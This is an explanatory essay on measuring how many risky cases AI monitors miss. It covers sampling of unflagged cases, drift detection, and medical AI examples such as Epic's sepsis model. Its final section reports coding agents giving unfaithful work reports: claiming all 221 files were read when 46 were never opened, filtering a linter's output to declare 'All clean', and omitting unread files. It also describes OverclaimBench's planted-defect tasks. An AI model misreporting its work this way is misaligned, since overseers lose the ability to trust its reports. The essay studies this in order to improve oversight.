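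In practice nobody knows the miss rates beforehand. Tang and colleagues offer an optional step in which investigators estimate them from a small pilot sample and switch to Neyman allocation only if they expect a worthwhile gain. In their simulations, this step reduced the typical error by about 4% when the risk score was a good guide. On the Duke data it gave no consistent improvement over a simple random sample.

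Importance sampling gives every case its own chance of selection, which rises with its score. Ideally it would select only misses, but that would require already knowing which cases they are. With an imperfect score, a few cases can dominate the estimate. Suppose the most suspicious sessions have a one-in-10 chance of selection and the least suspicious a one-in-1,000 chance. Reviewers find eight misses among the most suspicious sessions, which count as 80, so estimated recall is 83%. Then they find one more among the least suspicious, which counts as 1,000, and estimated recall falls to 27%. The method is right on average, but neither estimate is reliable for that month.

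*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods. The researchers, who work at Amazon, divide the cases into groups by something simple, such as the model's prediction, and allocate reviews in proportion to each group's size. Within each group, they make higher-scoring cases more likely to be selected. They then weight each error they find and add up the results across groups.

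They compared the methods on six datasets where they knew all the answers. The table shows some of their results. A value of 6 means a simple random sample would need about six times as many labels to be as precise as the method, and a value below 1 means the method did worse than one.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
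| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The combined method never did badly in these tests, which is a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows how far to trust the scores. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than choosing at random, and adding groups removed that disadvantage. However, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination can do worse than either method alone if the scores are a bad enough guide. Their error rates count both false alarms and misses, and even the lowest is more than four times the miss rate of the worse monitor in the million-session month.

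### How Pinterest measures the content its safety systems let through

Pinterest has used score-weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Posts that Pinterest removes before anyone sees them have no views, so the estimate mostly reflects content that enforcement missed or reached too late.

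In the daily sample, a post's chance of selection is proportional to this weight:

Weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The constant gives posts with a score near zero some chance of selection, and new posts without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median. A language model then labels the selected posts, and the system divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection. This applies the Horvitz-Thompson principle in a form that suits repeated draws. The risk score affects which posts the language model reads, but it never counts as a label.

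In the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues report, samples drawn using the score contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples of the same size that ignored it. They keep the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates, but they also ran a simulation with 300,000 invented posts, 0.5% of which broke the rules. Using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score, which favors high-scoring posts more strongly, narrowed it by about a further 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few posts with huge weights dominated the estimate.

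Making the simulated score less accurate, to imitate an outdated safety model, widened the intervals by 27% and then by 63%, but hardly changed the average estimate. This is a strength of the method, because a company can keep using a mediocre score without getting the wrong answer on average.

The simulation doesn't test the hardest case, though, which is a new kind of violation that the safety models don't recognize and so score near zero. Its violating posts had an average score of 0.8 and its harmless ones 0.2, so hardly any violations scored that low. Pinterest's method would still be unbiased in the hardest case, but most days' samples might contain none of the new violations.

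### Estimating the miss rate continuously

Reviewers can draw a sample as cases arrive instead of waiting until the end of the month. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a miss rate this way while language models are trained on mathematics problems. A simple program rewards correct answers, but it often rejects a correct answer because of its format, and these rejections are the misses.

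Each rejected answer has a 10% chance of an "appeal", in which a small language model checks it again. If the second check overturns the rejection, the answer counts as ten misses. Suppose the program accepts 400 answers in a batch of 1,024. About 62 of the 624 rejected answers go to appeal, and the second model overturns 17. The estimate is then 170 misses, and the miss rate is 170 / (170 + 400), or about 30%. To smooth out chance variation, the system adds 90% of its previous estimate to 10% of the new one. Because of this smoothing, the estimate takes about seven batches to move halfway to the new rate after a sudden change.

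In one training run, the second model overturned 27% of the rejections it checked. When Cai and colleagues used the running estimate to correct the training, the model's average score rose from 31.6% to 33.7%. This is only indirect evidence that the estimate was accurate, because the correction also worked well when they deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong miss rate. The calculation also assumes that every answer the program accepted is correct. The owner of a risk monitor can avoid that assumption by counting only the flags that reviewers have confirmed.

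Appeals work well here because misses are so common. If a company sent one unflagged session in 1,000 to a second reviewer, the reviewer would check about 33 sessions a day. Even with the worse monitor, the reviewer would find about one miss a month. The running estimate would stay near zero for weeks and then jump by 1,000 misses.

### Sampling in legal review and anti-money-laundering

Lawyers already use random samples to check software that sorts documents. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, people read those above a cut-off, and the rest go into a discard pile, or "null set". In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discard pile. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

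Suppose the search finds 60,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded ones and find 15 that are relevant, an elusion rate of 1%. That suggests 9,000 missed documents and a recall of 87%. But if the search had found only 3,000 relevant documents, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of 25%. When relevant documents are rare, a search can miss most of them and still have a low elusion rate. The worse monitor in the million-session month has an elusion rate of just 0.1%. Anyone reporting an elusion rate should therefore include the estimated recall.

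Banks use a narrower test, which bankers usually call below-the-line testing, on the software that looks for money laundering. Much of this software raises an alert when activity passes a threshold, such as a certain sum in cash deposits by one customer in a week. Analysts sample activity that fell just short of an alert, and investigators examine it as if it had raised one. If they find activity that the bank should have reported to the authorities, the bank has a reason to lower the threshold.

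This is an efficient way to set a threshold because investigators review the cases that a small change in the threshold would affect. But like reading only the 18,000 near-threshold sessions in the earlier example, it misses cases further away. A launderer who avoids cash altogether may be nowhere near any threshold, and a bank could pass this test every quarter without examining any of that launderer's payments. To estimate recall, a bank also has to sample the activity that no rule came close to flagging.

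### Is it worth the cost?

Waymo, the self-driving car company, has to estimate how often its cars make rare but serious mistakes. In *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), its researchers explain that measuring what their detection software misses means "finding sparse False Negatives in a very large collection of True Negatives", which they consider very difficult and slow. Instead, they tune the software to flag generously and have people check a sample of what it flags. Their statistical method assumes, for simplicity, that the software misses nothing.

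Tuning a monitor this way is sensible and probably reduces misses. But the researchers point out that their estimated rates will be too low if recall is low. Assuming that recall is high saves the money needed to measure it, but leaves the assumption untested.

But if each session takes five minutes to read, 30,000 sessions take 2,500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 16 people. One person could read the 2,000 flagged sessions in about a month. Few companies would pay 16 people every month to learn that their monitor probably has at least 80% recall.

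The company can spread the work over a year by reading 2,500 sessions a month, for a total of 30,000. If none is a miss, it can claim an average recall of about 80% for the year, assuming the months are alike, but that average could hide a bad final month. Score-weighted sampling also reduces the work, perhaps several times over, for the kinds of miss that the score can partly detect.

Language models can do much of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling by language model costs about 95% less than human review, and Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in each of the three policy areas. If the monitor's misses make up one session in 10,000, a model that wrongly labels just 0.1% of harmless sessions as risky will produce about ten false misses for every real one. People therefore have to check the sessions it labels risky, but there are only about 33 of these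 in a sample of 30,000. The labeling model may also overlook the same cases as the monitor, which is a more serious worry.

Sampling unflagged cases is most worthwhile where misses are fairly common or very harmful. Almost any hospital could afford to review 125 charts, as Duke did, and even a rough estimate of 45% to 87% for recall rules out the near-perfect figure a vendor might claim. Where misses are extremely rare, a company may reasonably choose a smaller sample, as long as it publishes the resulting wide interval.

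### The privacy of people whose cases looked harmless

Random sampling means reading the sessions of people who have given no grounds for suspicion, whereas a flag gives reviewers some reason to read a session. With 3,000 reviews, each unflagged session has a 0.3% chance of being selected. With 30,000, the chance is 3%, and an employee who runs 100 sessions in a month has about a 95% chance that a reviewer will read at least one of them.

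The software has already examined those sessions, so the objection is mainly to people reading them and to what might happen afterwards. Pinterest's safeguards address both concerns. A language model does most of the labeling and receives the content without the user's identity. According to Dobi and colleagues, the company restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. It also uses the labels only for measurement, so no user is penalized because a post was sampled. Limiting the labels to measurement is harder with AI agents. If a reviewer finds an agent leaking passwords, the company using it will have to act, and it should tell its staff so beforehand.

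Posts on Pinterest are also less private than a patient's chart or an employee's working session. A company could ask people's permission before sampling their sessions, but those who refuse may differ from those who agree, and someone misusing an agent has a reason to refuse. Tang and colleagues simulated a mild version of this problem, in which a patient's true condition slightly affected whether reviewers saw the chart. The recall estimates became biased, and the confidence intervals contained the true value less often. Removing names and account details before anyone reads the session is therefore better than letting people opt out.

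Some sessions, such as those that contain legal advice or medical records, may have to stay out of the sample. Weighting cannot correct for this, because those sessions have no chance of being selected. If a company leaves out its legal department, its estimate covers only misses in the other departments, and the company should say so when it publishes the recall figure.

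## The case for watching for drift without waiting for confirmed outcomes

A company that reads 2,500 unflagged sessions a month needs a year to reach 30,000, and by then it may have replaced both the monitor and the agents. Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems therefore track signals they can see the same day, such as the mix of incoming cases, the monitor's scores and the number of flags. These signals cost very little to collect and cover every case the monitor examines.

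Banks check for drift before outcomes are known because a bad loan takes months to default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses credit scorecards, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default (typically, miss three payments in 12 months). If a bank approves 100 customers with an average estimated risk of 5%, it expects five defaults, but it has to wait a year to count them. In the meantime, it keeps lending using the same scorecard. Banks therefore check regularly whether current customers still resemble the people whose records were used to build it.

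The owner of a risk monitor often has an even stronger reason than a bank to watch for drift without waiting for confirmed outcomes, because a company may never learn that an agent leaked a file. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted.

### What can change after deployment

Five kinds of change can alter a monitor's accuracy:

- The inputs change. The company starts using its agents to book travel, so the monitor reads sessions unlike those in its tests.
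- Prevalence changes. Risky sessions of the familiar kinds become more or less common.
- The definition of risky changes. The company bans agents from saving customer records in a shared calendar, so sessions that were acceptable last month are now violations.
- The monitor changes. Someone edits its prompt, moves its threshold or replaces the underlying model.
- The agents change. A new agent model carries out the same risky act by a different route, or writes less about what it is doing.

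OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable, so a monitor that relies on reading agents' reasoning could get worse even if the monitor itself doesn't change.

These changes can look alike. If flags rise by half, there may be more risky sessions, or someone may have lowered the threshold. Recorded inputs can also change when the underlying risk hasn't. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard on which more than two credit enquiries in two months indicate high risk. If a new lender looks up everyone's credit file for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and seems riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. This looks the same as a real change in the customers on the usual stability measures, so someone has to investigate.

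### Replaying a fixed test set

Engineers can isolate changes in the monitor by running it on the same stored cases every week and after every update. A lasting change in the results must then come from the monitor or the software around it.

Suppose the set contains 200 risky cases. The old version of the monitor catches 170 and the new version catches 160, so measured recall falls from 85% to 80%. If the versions had run on separate samples of 200 cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Because they ran on the same cases, engineers can compare them case by case. Say the new version catches four cases that the old one missed, and misses 14 that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The new version is therefore probably worse, unless the old version varies this much between its own runs.

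A fixed test set can't reveal the other four kinds of change, however often engineers replay it.

### Control charts on the flag rate

A control chart plots a statistic over time and sets off an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) adapt this tool from statistical process control to medical AI in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*.

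The monitor in the million-session month flags 2,000 sessions, or about 67 a day. If flags arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about eight. A common choice is to set the limits three standard deviations either side of the average, here at about 42 and 91. The count would then cross a limit by chance about once a year. A sudden drop matters as much as a rise, because it may mean the monitor has stopped receiving records from one of the company's tools.

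This simple chart reacts slowly to modest changes. If the average rises from 67 to 79 flags a day, about 12 days will pass before a single day's count crosses the upper limit. A CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") chart reacts sooner because it adds up small deviations. Each day, the engineers subtract 71 (the original average of 67 plus an allowance of four) from the number of flags and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it goes negative. With an alarm limit of 41, the chart would signal the rise in about six days on average.

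Real flags arrive less regularly than this. Agents run fewer sessions at weekends, and one faulty agent can produce 50 flags in an hour. Engineers should therefore set the limits from the monitor's own history, or they will get far more than one false alarm a year.

### The population stability index

A control chart tracks one number. To check whether a whole mix of cases has changed, engineers can compare its current distribution with an earlier one. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes doing the same with a model's outputs and raising an alarm if the difference between the two distributions exceeds a set limit.

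The population stability index (PSI) is a standard measure of this difference in banking. Engineers sort the cases into groups. If q is a group's share of cases in the reference period and p is its share now, then:

PSI = the sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, defines the index equivalently as the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) in both directions. As a rule of thumb, it treats a value below 0.1 as a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 as minor and above 0.2 as significant.

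Suppose a company's agents do three types of work, and the mix changes.

| Type of work | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Editing documents | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Web browsing | 10% | 20% | 0.07 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.09 |

By the rule of thumb, this is a very slight change, but the agents now browse the web twice as much, and browsing may be where outsiders can most easily manipulate them.

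The index is even less sensitive to rare cases. If one kind of risky session grew from 0.05% to 0.5% of all sessions, it would add only about 0.01 to the index, even though that tenfold increase could be a crisis for the company.

The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of sessions. With ten groups and only 100 sessions, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average. With a million sessions, chance produces about 0.00001, so an index of 0.00002 would be statistically significant even though the change has no practical importance. Du Pisanie and colleagues criticize both approaches because the rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically and significance tests are doubtful with very large samples.

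They also warn against watching only the average score. If one group of applicants becomes riskier and another becomes safer, the average may stay the same, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Engineers should compute the index for each important input as well as for the scores.

A large index doesn't show that the monitor has become less accurate, either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that methods based on data distributions need no labels, but that the shifts they detect may not affect performance. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that common measures of the distance between distributions could predict changes in accuracy to some extent when the data was changed artificially, but not reliably when the changes were natural.

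### Estimating accuracy from the monitor's own confidence

Many classifiers give a confidence with each answer, such as 90% sure that a case is harmless. Average confidence can be used to measure accuracy without labels only if those figures are right on average. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* found that on changed data, the classifiers' accuracy fell more than their confidence did, so their average confidence was higher than their accuracy.

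*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a better method, called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labeled cases. Engineers find the confidence level that exactly 100 of those cases, the number it got wrong, fall below, say 70%. After deployment, they count how many new cases fall below 70%. If 180 in 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 82%. On image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

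For a risk monitor, recall matters more than accuracy. Engineers can also estimate recall from the monitor's confidence, by adding up its estimated probabilities that each session is risky. In the million-session month, suppose these probabilities average 20% among the 2,000 flagged sessions and 0.01% among the 998,000 others. That implies the monitor caught 400 risky sessions and missed about 100, for a recall of 80%.

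This estimate depends almost entirely on the monitor's 0.01% figure for unflagged sessions. If the true figure is 0.1%, there are about 1,000 misses and recall is 29%. For the estimate to be reliable, the monitor's probabilities would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point on the sessions where it may have missed the risk. If attackers switch to a method that the monitor classifies as ordinary work, the estimate will stay at 80% while actual recall falls.

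### Why no method works for every kind of change

Garg and colleagues prove that this problem goes beyond confidence scores. Even someone who knows everything about the original labeled data, and everything about the new cases except their labels, can't work out a classifier's accuracy on the new cases without assuming something about how the data changed.

Suppose the monitor caught 400 of 500 risky sessions at launch. This month it flags 4,000 sessions instead of 2,000, and engineers can see only which sessions it flagged. One explanation, called covariate shift, is that sessions of the type it flags have become more common but are as likely to be risky as before. Another, called label shift, is that there are more risky sessions, but risky and harmless sessions each look the same as before.

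| | At launch | Now, under covariate shift | Now, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Risky sessions caught | 400 | 800 | about 2,400 |
| Misses | 100 | about 100 | about 600 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Recall | 80% | 89% | 80% |

Both explanations fit the number of flags, but one implies six times as many misses as the other. An engineer who knows which explanation is right can correct for it. For covariate shift, this means giving more weight to labeled cases whose features have become more common, and for label shift, to cases whose label has become more common. But the correction for one kind of shift gives the wrong answer if the other kind has occurred.

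Reviewers could read a few hundred flagged sessions to see whether precision is closer to 20% or 60%. This would help a great deal, but it requires labels and wouldn't show how many risky sessions the monitor misses. That number could be large if the definition of risky has changed, or if agents have started causing harm in ways the monitor doesn't recognize.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, set themselves a more modest goal than estimating accuracy. They want an alarm that goes off when a change makes the model worse and stays silent when a change is harmless. Their method has three steps:

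1. Train the model so that its last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single fixed one.
2. Draw many samples of ordinary cases. For each sample, try a number of different settings and record the highest share of cases on which any of them disagrees with the model's main answer.
3. After deployment, repeat the calculation on new cases, and raise the alarm if the disagreement is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded values.

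The reasoning is that if several equally plausible versions of a model disagree about the new cases, its training probably didn't settle how to handle them. The researchers tested the method on heart disease data, photographs, tissue slides from different hospitals and hospital patient records. They report that it raised few false alarms when changes were harmless and detected harmful changes at rates competitive with earlier methods. Their mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions about the change, as they must, given Garg and colleagues' result. The method also needs access to the inside of the model, so a company whose monitor runs on a rented language model couldn't apply it directly.

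### When the flag rate stays steady and recall falls

A new kind of miss can leave all of these signals unchanged. Suppose a company has 500 risky sessions in March and the monitor catches 400 of them. By September there are 800, because some attackers have adopted a method the monitor doesn't recognize, and the monitor still catches 400.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
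| Confirmed as risky | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| Risky sessions in total | 500 | 800 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

The control chart shows no change because the number of flags is the same. The stability index hardly moves because the extra 300 sessions are only 0.03% of the total. The monitor performs as well as before on the fixed test set. If it gives the new attacks low risk scores, its own estimate of recall also stays near 80%.

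Some companies make this worse by deliberately keeping the number of flags constant. If a team can review 2,000 sessions a month and sets the threshold each month to flag that many, the flag rate can't reveal drift. The team should chart the threshold instead. If it has to keep rising to hold the number at 2,000, scores are going up.

The case for watching for drift is that alarms help a company decide when to spend money on labels, even though the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that recall is unchanged. A company that can't afford to read 30,000 random sessions every month can read a few thousand when the inputs change or a new agent model arrives. But it should also read some sessions on a fixed schedule, because the decline in the table would never set off an alarm.

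### When a successful alert looks like a false alarm

Waiting for outcomes can also mislead, because people who act on an alert may prevent the event it predicted. Feng and colleagues study a model that predicts which hospital patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days. If the model predicts a high risk, a clinician may schedule a follow-up appointment within five days. If the appointment prevents the return, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records because the flagged patient never came back.

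Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return if nobody intervened, so its true precision is 40%. Clinicians schedule appointments for 80 of the 100, and these prevent half of the returns in that group. Sixteen of the treated patients and eight of the untreated ones still return. The appointments have therefore lowered the observed precision to 24%, although the model itself has not changed.

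Such a model can also get worse without any change in its observed precision. Suppose only 30 of the 100 patients it flags would now return without help, and clinicians, who have lost some trust in it, schedule only 40 appointments. Six of those 40 patients and 18 of the other 60 return, so observed precision is still 24%.

The bias is reversed among unflagged patients. If clinicians, for their own reasons, give some of these patients extra care, fewer return, and the model looks better at identifying safe patients than it is.

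One correction uses the patients who received no appointment to represent the whole group. In the first example, 20 of the 100 patients had no appointment, so each counts as five, and the eight who returned count as 40. This recovers the true precision of 40%, provided the untreated patients are like the treated ones. Hospitals can ensure this by assigning appointments at random with known probabilities, though few would want to withhold care from patients they believe to be at risk. If clinicians choose whom to treat, hospitals must assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The correction can't be used if clinicians treat every patient the model flags, because it relies on data from untreated patients.

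In a simulation, Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring procedures that allow for this problem with a naive one that only tracks observed results. Each of the six paired one of three criteria with one of two data sources, either records of treatments clinicians chose freely or records of treatments assigned at random. The criteria were average performance, performance within chosen groups of patients, and whether the model's risk estimates were too extreme for any group. The researchers made the model worse at step 500 of 4,000 and measured how long each procedure took to detect the change.

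The naive procedure was the fastest to detect the decline when the model got worse for all patients, partly because clinicians' response to the model had already lowered observed precision. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the procedures that accounted for treatment, checking for overly extreme risk estimates was consistently the best at detecting the decline. Randomized treatment sped up detection in only some scenarios. These results come from simulated patients, and the best procedure may differ elsewhere, but they are a good reason not to treat falling precision as proof that a model is failing.

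Missing outcomes are less of a problem for monitors of AI agents if reviewers judge what the agent tried to do instead of what happened afterwards. When a monitor blocks an agent from sending out a password, no leak follows, but the attempt is still in the log. A fraud team that waits for customers to complain gets no such record, because nobody complains about a payment that the bank blocked.

### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

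Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on what can and can't be learned from alert counts. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in 2021. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers checked whether the score reached the alert threshold before sepsis began. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, giving it a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, clinicians who reassessed patients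 at every high score would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, but that its analysis wasn't wrong.

Watching for drift would probably not have exposed this problem, because a drift check compares a monitor with its past. A monitor that has always missed two-thirds of cases can look stable.

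The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a better test of drift checks, because the patients changed suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a week that began three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with one that began three weeks after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

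Hospitals could have noticed the change sooner by charting the share of patients with an alert than by charting the number of alerts. In the week that began seven days after the first case, the hospitals had 911 alerts a day, well within the range of the previous nine weeks. But they had fewer patients, and the share with an alert had already risen to 10.6%, higher than in any of those weeks. The stability index would have been less useful, because sorting patients into those with and without an alert gives an index of only 0.10 for the whole change from 9% to 21%, at the bottom of the "minor" range.

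The hospitals couldn't have learned from even a perfect chart whether the model had become less accurate. They had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers didn't measure accuracy. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives some reason for concern, since it describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several conditions. Pausing the alerts was defensible even without knowing whether accuracy had fallen, because nurses couldn't keep up with them.

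In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own patients. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, running the old one silently alongside it. They set each version's threshold to give a recall of 60%, so the two versions differ in how many false alarms they produce.

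| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision at 60% recall | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site. But the threshold for 60% recall was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so the same score means very different things in different hospitals. At the four sites, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

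The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before they had a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores for patients without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there. Some of them were probably ill on arrival, when no model could have given much warning, but a hospital that relies on alerts still needs to know about them.

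Feedback may also have made the second version look better than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help create the label that confirms it. This is the reverse of the problem with readmissions, where acting on an alert makes it look wrong. The researchers think a large effect is unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and each site had already used alerts from the first version.

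Hospitals can avoid this feedback by running a model silently before anyone sees its alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did this with the untuned second version on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston, and reported the results in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model had a recall of 62% and a precision of 14.5% when judged once per stay. Its precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when judged hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience.

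They also tested what would happen if each alert silenced further alerts for that patient for eight hours, as many hospitals do to reduce the burden on staff. The area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The researchers think early false alarms suppressed later alerts, closer to when sepsis began. A hospital that introduced such a rule would see fewer alerts, which might well please its staff, but it could miss more of the ones that mattered. Engineers should record such a rule as a change to the monitor, even though the model itself is the same.

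### Monitoring closed radiology products

Hospitals often buy AI products whose inner workings they can't examine. The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. With so few plans in place, even an imperfect check could be an improvement.

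In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a check for commercial software that looks for brain bleeds on scans. They trained five models of different designs to do the same job. The five models read each scan too, and the share that agree with the software's answer is used as a measure of confidence. The radiologist can rely on the software more when all five agree, and should look again if only one does. The method needs only the scan and the software's answer, so it works on a closed product, and a hospital could chart the average agreement each week to look for drift.

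On nearly 3,000 scans, the warnings were clearly worthwhile when the product reported a bleed, however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, false alarms often outweighed the gains if bleeds were rare.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the product clears 982 people, two of them wrongly. If the five models flag one of the two misses and 5% of the 980 correct clearances, a radiologist has to recheck 50 scans to find one missed bleed. That might be acceptable for brain bleeds, which can kill. At the prevalence in the million-session month, the same 5% would mean rechecking about 50,000 sessions.

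The five models can also make the same mistakes as the product. Fang and colleagues found that their method usually failed on scans that radiologists find hard too, such as those with extremely subtle bleeds. It was also less reliable for some groups of patients, probably because the training data contained too few of them. The method needs labeled scans for each new task, though the gains began to level off after about a quarter of the training data. A hospital has to pay for some labels at the start and would probably need more if its scanners or patients changed enough to cause errors in both the five models and the product.

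## The case for checking an agent's report against a record it did not write

A company can measure recall and watch for drift only if it knows which cases its monitor examined. It knows this for a simple classifier, because ordinary software feeds in every case and stores a score for each one. An agent, however, decides which records to open, how much of each to read and when to stop, and then writes its own account of the work. If an agent has to review 300 sessions and reports "No issues found", the company can't tell from that report whether it opened all 300 or only 100.

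A language model can report a check it never performed, or perform one and discard the part of the result that matters. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran Biome, a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line gave the number of files and showed that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

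### The plan, the log and the report

An agent can leave three records of a task: the plan it states beforehand, the execution log and the final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but not the log.

An auditor without access to the log might compare the report with the plan, but agreement between those two is weak evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, converted all three records into sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far each agent departed from its plan:

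Divergence = 1 − (steps shared by plan and log, in the same order) / (steps in the plan)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is one third. If the agent then reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan but only two thirds of it matches the log. The researchers subtract the second share from the first. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the work the agent did.

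Across 2,327 sessions the median result was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report leaned towards that plan (rank correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse, because a typical report contained only four claims, and a sequence that resembles the plan doesn't prove that any particular statement is false. Still, sessions where the agent dropped its plan are where the auditor is most likely to find a report that matches the plan instead of the work.

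A report can be unfaithful because it makes a false claim or because it omits something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from one task, a review of 221 files of payments software. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. An agent built on GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent didn't mention that it had left 85 files unopened.

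### OverclaimBench

Both examples come from OverclaimBench, a test that Smyth and colleagues built to measure how often agents misreport the extent of their work. It has five file-review tasks, each with planted defects.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
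| Release check on payments software | 221 | 4 | A command checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

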